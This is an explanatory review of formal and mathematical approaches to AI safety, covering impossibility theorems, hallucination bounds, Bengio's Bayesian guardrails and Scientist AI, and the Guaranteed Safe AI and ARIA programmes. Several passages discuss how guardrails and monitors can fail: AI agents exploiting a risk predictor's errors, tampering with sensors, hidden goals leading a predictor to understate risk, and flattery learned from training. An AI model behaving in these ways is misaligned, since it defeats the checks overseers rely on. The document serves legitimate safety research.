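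This method also needs the limit on input length, because knowing that a program always stops is not enough. In a variation on one of Pérez-Acle's constructions, a program receives a number n, runs P for n steps, and misbehaves only if P has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, but it is safe on all inputs only if P never stops, so deciding whether it is safe is as hard as the halting problem.

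Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent that calls a language model in a loop might never stop, even if the model stops after each answer, so the whole agent needs a limit on its steps. They stress that a system that always halts may still be misaligned, even if the question of its alignment is decidable.

The paper offers a more practical design in which a filter replaces any output that the judge function rejects with a default output that it accepts. The judge function therefore accepts every final output, whatever the network computes. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge function, which the paper assumes already exists. More broadly, the paper recommends building AI from parts with proven properties, as the Guaranteed Safe AI programme also proposes.

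### Theorems and headlines in recent papers

Other recent papers claim much more. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility" for safe AI. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) argues that every useful neural network must fail catastrophically. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. The table compares a result each paper supports with the conclusion it claims.

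| Work | Supported result | Announced conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yao, *The Alignment Trap* | No known method verifies safety quickly in every case | Perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible |
| Yao, *Safe Universal Approximators* | Large networks of a common type have many points where their slope changes | Any useful network has unavoidable catastrophic failures |
| Gumbau Mezquita | No algorithm decides, for every program, whether an update preserves its safety status | No system can be both general and certifiably safe over time |
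| Pérez-Acle | No checkable rulebook approves all safe programs and no unsafe ones | The same, with an explicit statement that it gives no probability of harm |

*The Alignment Trap* contains a sound proof about verification. The proof starts with a logical formula whose variables are yes-or-no, and constructs a policy that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The policy is always safe only if the formula is always true, and nobody knows a method that can check this quickly for every formula. But engineers routinely solve large instances of similar problems when they verify chip designs, so the theorem doesn't establish that a particular AI system is too hard to check.

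Another of the paper's theorems is about how rare safe policies are. For four-bit inputs, there are 16 possible inputs and 2^16, or 65,536, policies for answering yes or no to each. Yao assumes that only one of these policies is safe, which amounts to assuming that every input has exactly one safe answer. The safe fraction of 1 in 65,536 follows from that assumption. If one answer is dangerous on only three of the inputs and either answer is harmless on the other 13, the safe fraction is 1 in 8.

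Yao also argues that safe policies, meaning those with a safety margin of at least some number ε, have zero volume among all possible settings of a network's parameters. According to the proof, an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always push the margin below ε. That is false for a policy with a margin well above ε, because the paper treats the margin as a continuous function of the parameters. If ε is 0.01 and a policy's margin is 0.05, all policies with sufficiently similar parameters are safe too, and together they have a positive volume. In the paper's simulation, which used a different measure of safety, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies (about 186) met the safety threshold. Random sampling would almost certainly find none in a set with zero volume.

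The paper on universal approximators depends even more heavily on a definition, in this case of "catastrophic". Many networks use *ReLU* neurons, which output zero when their combined input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The output bends where the combined input crosses zero, and Yao counts these places as catastrophic, although the output doesn't jump there. A heater control that gives no power above 20 degrees, and slightly more power for each degree below that, would have a catastrophe at 20 degrees under this definition.

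In one of Yao's examples, the largest safe network has a size of about 0.000028, measured in neurons or parameters, so even a single neuron is about 35,000 times too large. A definition of safety that no network can satisfy can't be used to tell which networks are dangerous. Real networks do have a related weakness, in that tiny, deliberate changes to an input can cause serious errors, but this was established by experiments and doesn't follow from the existence of bends.

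Gumbau Mezquita uses standard theorems and concedes that, in principle, an exhaustive search can verify any one fixed, finite system. Gumbau Mezquita's objection to Melo and colleagues is that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite hardware configurations, but a developer usually needs a guarantee for only one configuration. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system could become a different system, and proves that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will preserve its safety status.

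The paper infers that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and it defines such a system as no longer general. The inference fails whether or not we accept that definition. Suppose safety means answering every input with 0 or 1. Version 0 of a program answers 0 to input 0 and 1 to everything else. Each update shifts all the answers one place along and puts another 0 at the start, so version t answers 0 to inputs 0 to t and 1 to the rest. The program never stops changing, but a short proof shows that every version is safe. The theorem's conditions can still hold, because the same update rule could make other programs unsafe, for example by putting a forbidden 2 at the start of the answers of any program whose first answer was 1.

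Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can fool any verifier that sees only a finite number of its answers, by misbehaving on other inputs. This limits testing, but not proofs about a system's code, which can cover every input, as the seL4 proof does.

### A lower bound on false answers

Some impossibility results are more useful to developers because they identify a cause of failure and estimate how often it occurs. Language models often *hallucinate*, or state falsehoods confidently. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower bound on how often models hallucinate about certain facts. Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang generalized the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The generalized bound applies to base models, before any further training as assistants.

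The 2025 proof compares generating answers with classifying them. Suppose there are V valid answers and E plausible errors. A classifier has to label answers as valid or not, where half of its test cases are valid answers drawn from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as this classifier, by labelling an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The classifier can go wrong in two ways:

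- It accepts some errors. The model generates each of these with a probability above 1/E, so it generates them at a total rate at least equal to the share of errors the classifier accepts.
- It rejects some valid answers. If the model matches the training source, it gives all the rejected answers together about as much probability as they have in that source. The valid ones can account for at most V/E of this, so the rest goes to errors.

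Adding the two gives

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ

where δ measures *miscalibration*, the difference between the model and the training source in the total probability of answers above the threshold. The factor of 2 is there because each kind of test case makes up only half of the test.

Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a classifier can't separate true statements about them from false ones unless the facts were in its training data. The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples about such facts whose fact appears only once. If one of these examples were removed at random, the chance that the remaining data didn't contain its fact would equal the singleton rate, so a new example has about the same chance of concerning an unseen fact. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a calibrated base model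 has to guess on about 20% of questions from the same source, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. Its error rate is therefore at least about 20%, apart from corrections that shrink with more data and more possible wrong answers.

A model can escape the bound by answering "I don't know". Suppose it does so for the 20% of questions whose answers it never saw. The training source usually gives a date in these cases, so the model is miscalibrated, with a δ of about 20%, and the lower bound falls to about zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of known answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined all other questions.

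"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination after further training partly to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold and penalizing errors accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer, so answering would raise its expected score only if it was more than 90% likely to be right.

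OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the rest. Scoring by accuracy alone would rank o4-mini first, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

OpenAI's announcement called the belief that hallucinations are inevitable a misconception, because models can abstain from answering. *Computerworld* nonetheless reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had admitted hallucinations were mathematically inevitable.

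A different theorem does support a kind of inevitability. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, uses an argument like Turing's to prove that no language model can match every computable source of correct answers. It counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including abstaining. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that the infinitely many questions a model fails on may be ones people almost never ask. They proved that hallucinations can become statistically negligible with enough good training data.

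Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns tested the 2024 bound in 2025 on simple statistical models and small neural networks. Hallucination increased with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, as the theorem suggests. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and reduced hallucination by up to 40%. The bound had implied that developers could get fewer false answers by accepting worse calibration, but these experiments don't establish how well this would work in large language models.

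## Bengio's bounds on harm from a predictor

A checker can keep an AI system safe by blocking every action it can't confirm is safe, even if it blocks some safe ones too. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to build such a checker from a system that only makes predictions. He leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, and told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". Two papers by Bengio and his collaborators support this plan with theorems. One paper bounds the probability that an action causes harm, and the other bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

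### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a system with a list of theories about how the world works, one of which is true. Each theory gives a probability of harm for any action an agent proposes. The system updates each theory's posterior probability as data arrive, and a guardrail blocks actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Suppose the system is considering three theories:

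| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action causes harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0120 |

The products add up to 0.0169, so the average risk is about 1.7%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action. But if C is true, the real risk is 60%. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Always deferring to the most worried member would be safe, but some members are much less credible than others, so the system needs a rule for which theories to consider.

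If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the rule is to pick the theory with the largest product and use its harm probability. In this example, that theory is C, which gives a 60% probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, from some point on, this estimate is never below the true risk. With enough data, the true theory gets the highest posterior and keeps it. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it assigns harm a higher probability.

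The theorem doesn't establish when that point comes. If the posteriors were 0.90, 0.095 and 0.005, the rule would pick B and estimate the risk at 5%. If C were true, that estimate would be far too low.

### A bound that holds at every step

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely independent. A more general theorem covers this case by using the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. This reciprocal never rises on average, because the true theory generates the data. Suppose a coin is fair, and the system gives a probability of 1/2 to the theory that it is fair and 1/2 to a rival theory that it lands heads 90% of the time. The reciprocal starts at 2. Heads raises it to 2.8 and tails lowers it to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

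Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits the chance that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value to at most 1/k. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior (its probability before any data) is therefore at most δ.

Bengio and colleagues count a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is plausible at every step. The highest risk among the plausible theories is then at least the true risk. The table shows the resulting bound for the three theories above, assuming each had a prior of 1/3.

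| α | Plausible theories | Bound on the risk | Required δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.02 | A, B and C | 60% | Can be arbitrarily small |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | A and B | 5% | More than 6% |
| Above 0.08 | A | 0.1% | More than 24% |

A user who wants 95% confidence has to accept the 60% bound, even though the system assigns 98% probability to theories on which the risk is 5% or less.

The same approach can help against sensor tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when sensors record it. Both fit the data equally well until the sensors fail, so a small enough α very probably keeps both on the plausible list until then. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

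### When the true theory is missing

Both theorems assume realizability, which here means that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. Suppose the list contains only A, B and C, but the true theory is a fourth one, under which the action has a 90% probability of causing harm. No choice of α can then give a bound above 60%.

More data may not correct the error. In a variation on an example by Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time or that it does so 30% of the time. After 10,000 flips, it would not be unusual to have 100 more heads than tails, yet that would put the odds at about 10^37 to 1 in favor of the 70% theory. If tails counts as harm, the guardrail will then put the risk at 30% when it is really 50%. With further flips, the odds will keep switching from one theory to the other and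 never settle.

An online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that checking realizability amounts to solving the original safety problem. Knowing that the list contains a correct theory requires knowing that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible, and anyone who knew that would hardly need the guarantee. The objection is strong for systems in open-ended settings but weaker for small, closed tasks, where engineers may be able to list every possibility.

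According to the critique, the bound also has no approximate version when realizability fails. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, the posterior can still concentrate on the listed theories closest to the truth. This doesn't restore the bound, because a theory can predict most observations well and still be wrong about a rare harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), by Bengio and colleagues, also assumes realizability. It defends the assumption by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which should make every known scientific model expressible. However, longer theories get exponentially smaller priors, which would make the earlier bound very cautious. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is roughly 2^(−100), and 95% confidence requires an α below about 4 × 10^(−32).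 Theories with almost no support would then count as plausible, and some of them may predict disaster from harmless actions. The 2024 paper lists such overcaution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior might help.

### An experiment with exploding machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines the average reward of each lever, so there are 1,024 theories. An episode lasts up to 25 rounds, but it ends early if a reward exceeds a limit and the machine explodes.

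Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail based on the general theorem blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005, at the cautious end of the scale. The true theory was always on the list, so the experiment didn't test the case where realizability fails.

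Even a guardrail that used the true theory and a 10% threshold often failed to protect the agent. An agent that takes a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds has a 93% chance of dying. Limiting the risk of each action therefore doesn't limit the risk of a whole deployment to the same level.

For larger problems, nobody can compute the exact posterior over realistic theories, so a neural network would have to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

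### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A neural network that estimates risks could itself be dangerous if training gave it goals that it could advance by understating those risks. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people makes the assistants "care" about the effects of their answers, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. LawZero's alternative, *Scientist AI*, is built around a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The 2026 paper describes three main features of the design.

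*Contextualization* separates facts from claims. If a website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the training data include the fact that the website made this claim. The claim itself becomes a separate statement, to which the Predictor must assign a probability. Users can then ask what is true instead of what a person would say. The paper sets requirements for this process but provides no finished algorithm.

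*Consequence-invariant training* means that nothing in training rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. It learns from a fixed dataset, and developers are not allowed to choose between saved versions based on how accurate their forecasts were after deployment. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of publishing an answer.

Bengio and colleagues also state this requirement mathematically. If two futures are interchangeable under the prior, training must treat them alike. Suppose a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and publishing a forecast influences which way it moves. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it towards −5. It could still steer it towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The requirement applies to the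 training process, since a partly trained predictor will usually break the symmetry through ordinary errors.

The *guardrail* uses the Predictor to compare the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. Raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from one in a million to two in a million.

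### The theorem about training

In the paper's main safety theorem, a predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. They prove that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

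where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases the share within a band. The proof is short. At any step, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound rises to 1, which every probability satisfies. The theorem requires only that C be finite, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

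In its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the paper as a mathematical argument that the chance of a dangerous predictor is extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but adds that this is "not an absolute guarantee". The theorem proves only that the chance is small if C × R is small, and the arguments that C × R is small are informal.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

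Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot with the Predictor as its guardrail. Severely harming 100 users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). They present this figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

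Without independence, the share could be very different. If a single misconception, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues expect such a misconception to conflict with related statements in the data, which would raise the predictor's loss. But R is the largest share in any band, including those with a high loss, so moving the predictor to another band doesn't make R small. An appendix partly addresses this with a sharper bound that weights each band by how likely training is to be in that band.

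The appendix also works out an idealized geometric case, in which a predictor's errors point in a random direction. Suppose 10,000 of a million dimensions matter for the harm. On average, 1% of the squared error lies in those 10,000 dimensions, and the probability that at least 2% does is no more than about 10^(−850). If real networks tended to make more errors in those dimensions, so that the average was 2%, the calculation would no longer show that a 2% share is unlikely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can fail in this way.

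Scherlis and Belrose's estimate implies that randomly sampled networks almost never perform like trained ones, so sampling can't settle the question. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors with a similar loss instead. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

### Whether training favors them

The rarity of dangerous predictors would not be enough to make them an unlikely result of training, because training can favor rare networks, as the dispute over counting arguments for scheming showed. Bengio and colleagues reply that their objective rewards accuracy and never rewards harm. Training could then favor dangerous predictors only if danger happened to be linked to something that affects training, such as the size of the gradient.

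This is a good reason to expect a smaller C than in training that rewards outcomes, but it doesn't prove that C is small enough. Suppose the easiest way to reduce the loss early in training is to treat official assurances of safety as true. Many predictors at that stage would then share a blind spot, even though training didn't reward them for causing harm. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether gradients and similar measurements can identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors among predictors with the same loss. If these measurements can, C may be large.

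A network might also develop hidden goals that its objective never rewarded. The design makes such goals harder to hide because a component called the Explainer proposes the statements behind a prediction, and the Predictor must then estimate their probabilities. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper is more cautious and accepts that a network could have beliefs it can't express in words. It argues that a hidden goal would still have to produce many coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on C and R.

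The paper also has a weaker result that doesn't involve C, for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal Bayesian posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as that posterior would be behind the same guardrail. The result gives no protection against a dangerous predictor earlier in training, and it assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe over a whole deployment. If 10,000 harmless-looking answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.001, and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold.

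The 2026 paper proposes several experiments but reports none. They include checking whether a predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true".

### Harms the theorem leaves out

The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the real risk. If nothing in the data suggests that a new compound is toxic, a predictor doesn't count as dangerous for approving its release. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. The theorems also exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An honest mistake could still be catastrophic if one wrong answer were enough, and the argument from coordination does little to rule this out.

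The analysis also doesn't cover adversarial queries, datasets designed to produce harmful predictions, or interactions between several Predictors. People must specify in advance what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question. They add that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think their theorem can tolerate an imperfect definition because training never optimizes the Predictor against that definition.

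### Agents built around the predictor

Anyone with access to a good predictor can turn it into an agent by adding a program that queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carries out that action. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that no theorem about training can prove that nobody will do this, so preventing it is a problem of governance. Another critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the project hasn't thought through the consequences of success and will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

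Bengio and colleagues don't want to rule out agents, but they would put any goals in separate code that people can inspect, and have the Predictor check what that code does. This could make an agent's goals easier to see, but only if its builders adopt the design. The paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work, and LawZero says it is now researching them. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate aim is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. Those models may already be agents with goals of their own, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

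*AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives an example that illustrates why. An AI agent handling an appeal to restore a video consulted a risk-prediction tool, which forecast zero risk. The agent took this as confirmation that it had met the procedural conditions for the appeal and went ahead with its original plan. The tool was not Scientist AI, but an agent could misread an honest predictor's forecast in the same way.

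## The Guaranteed Safe AI programme

Bengio's guardrails belong to a family of proposals called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. In these proposals, an AI system's output can't affect the world until a separate program has established that the output is safe enough according to a mathematical model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the common approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can find failures but can't rule them out. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

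### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in the world model and produces an auditable guarantee.

Suppose a neural network controls a power grid, and the specification requires the grid's frequency to stay within 0.2 hertz of 50 hertz. In the world model, changes in supply and demand can raise or lower the frequency by up to 0.05 hertz each second. Suppose the verifier has also established that each second the network at least halves any deviation of up to 0.2 hertz. A deviation within the limit is then at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 hertz a second later, so a grid that starts within the limit will always stay there.

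This world model only has to allow for everything that could really happen, which makes it a *sound overapproximation*. It doesn't have to predict the disturbances or give their probabilities. If a large power station fails and shifts the frequency by 0.3 hertz, the deviation can reach 0.4 hertz. The proof is still valid, but the limit of 0.05 hertz, which was a linking assumption, was false.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

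| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator produced by training | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardized tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomized tests built from a template |
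| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks representing some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
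| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that people can read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The grid argument would reach level 10, because a person can follow it, but its specification is only at level 3. The levels can also vary within one system, which might have a stricter model of its sensors than of the people around it.

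A world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in a million and one step per second, this lower bound is about 92% for a day but only 7% for 30 days. The real probability may be much higher, because an error in the model doesn't always cause harm, but guaranteeing safety over long periods still requires an extremely reliable model.

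### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

The grid argument relies on the assumption that the network halves every deviation. Such properties are hard to prove for neural networks, and most research has focused on *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a particular input can't change the network's answer.

For example, suppose a tiny network accepts an input (x, y) if the score ReLU(x + y − 0.5) − ReLU(x − y) is positive. When x and y are both 0.5, the score is 0.5. If each can change by up to 0.1, the first term is at least 0.3 and the second is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.1 and the network accepts every input in that range. If each can change by up to 0.15, the same method gives a lower limit of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is too low to prove that the network accepts every input, although the true score never falls below 0.2.

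The method overestimates the worst case because it calculates the worst case for each term separately, and the overestimate tends to grow from layer to layer. Exact methods account for every combination of neurons being on or off, but n neurons can have up to 2^n combinations.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons. By 2022 the benchmarks in the annual neural network verification competition included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. LLaMA2-70B has about 500 times as many. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for verification tools. The problem is easier if a tool treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he argues that its conclusions are then irrelevant to the real model.

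Size isn't the only obstacle, because a classifier can be robust and still be wrong.

Guaranteed Safe AI tries to check an AI's proposed actions instead of verifying its network. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, accepts that existing verification methods are unlikely to be practical for language models. He proposes a *gatekeeper* between the AI and the world. The AI can use any method to choose an action, but it must supply a proof that the action meets the specification, and a small trusted program checks the proof. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the gatekeeper can refuse any action that comes without a proof.

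For a physical system, the proof can be a *certificate*, such as a function that measures how far the grid is from a stable state and provably falls at every step. Training a second neural network may produce such a function when people can't find one, and checking the function is much easier than finding it.

### The dispute over world models

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can model the physical world well enough for strong guarantees about the most serious AI threats. Engineers formally verified the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered bugs in the code, but it did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would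 reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that approves a sequence only after verifying that its risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

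Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, suggests a more ambitious check in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). This check would model whether any protein encoded by a virus could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in.

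| Guarantee | What the world model must cover | Harm it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only approved sequences | The machine and its software | Mistakes in the list, or approved pieces that someone later combines |
| No viral protein it makes can open a way into human cells | Interactions between viral proteins and cell surfaces | Toxins, or DNA that someone inserts directly into cells |
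| Nothing it makes can harm anyone | Human bodies and everything people might do with the product | None, but nobody can build this model |

The first two guarantees are more feasible because they concern a narrower property than harm. Dickson's objection, though strong against a general proof of harmlessness, is therefore much weaker against them. However, they also block harmless products. Ammann accepts that the protein check would rule out some helpful gene therapies, and an approved list would exclude every new sequence until the board had reviewed it.

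Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the difficulty, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather analyse specific threats directly. But moving the difficulty is useful if the world model is simpler than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. A short program can therefore confirm that every move is legal even if nobody understands how the player chooses its moves.

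Power grids may be similar, since engineers understand much of how they work. A chatbot's effects depend on what its readers do, which may be harder to model than the chatbot itself. Ammann doesn't consider Guaranteed Safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, but recommends it for areas with well-understood science and little chaotic behavior.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of reliably carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't show that people could audit such a model. Also, an AI carrying out a plan only has to predict that plan's consequences accurately, whereas a guarantee has to cover every action the verifier might approve.

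Another defence against errors in the world model is a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup controller if they diverge. It is then enough to prove that the backup could still recover the system after the main controller's next few steps, which is easier than proving long-term safety. On the power grid, a monitor could respond to disturbances that gradually grew beyond 0.05 hertz, but a sudden shift of 0.3 hertz could breach the safety limit before the backup took over.

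### How ARIA's programme has changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a practical attempt at this approach. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate valuable uses of AI under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

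ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory and, in 2025, offered £14.2 million for software tools. In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on safety guarantees for applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*). Another £18 million was to fund machine-learning research at a non-profit organization.

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in late 2025, shortly before applications closed, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and that many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would probably arrive soon anyway.

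It then dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use equally powerful AI without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added in the programme's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

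The programme now aims to use AI to write and verify software. Its 2026 call offered each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million to work in eight-week rounds, with an independent group attacking the results. ARIA has chosen eight projects, worth £22 million in total, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Physical applications are still at an early stage. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now testing AI tools with industrial partners. This work is useful preparation, but it is still far from an AI system running a supply chain under a safety guarantee.

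ARIA said it changed direction because of the speed and availability of AI, not the difficulty of modelling physical systems, so the change doesn't prove Dickson right. But Dickson had expected formal verification to remain useful for the software that runs infrastructure, which is close to ARIA's new target. The new guarantees would apply more to what AI produces than to how it behaves. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first test case, could block attacks over a network but couldn't stop an AI system from persuading an employee to let it in.

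### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

ARIA's new plan depends on AI greatly reducing the work needed to produce proofs. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), verifying the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years, or roughly three per thousand lines of code.

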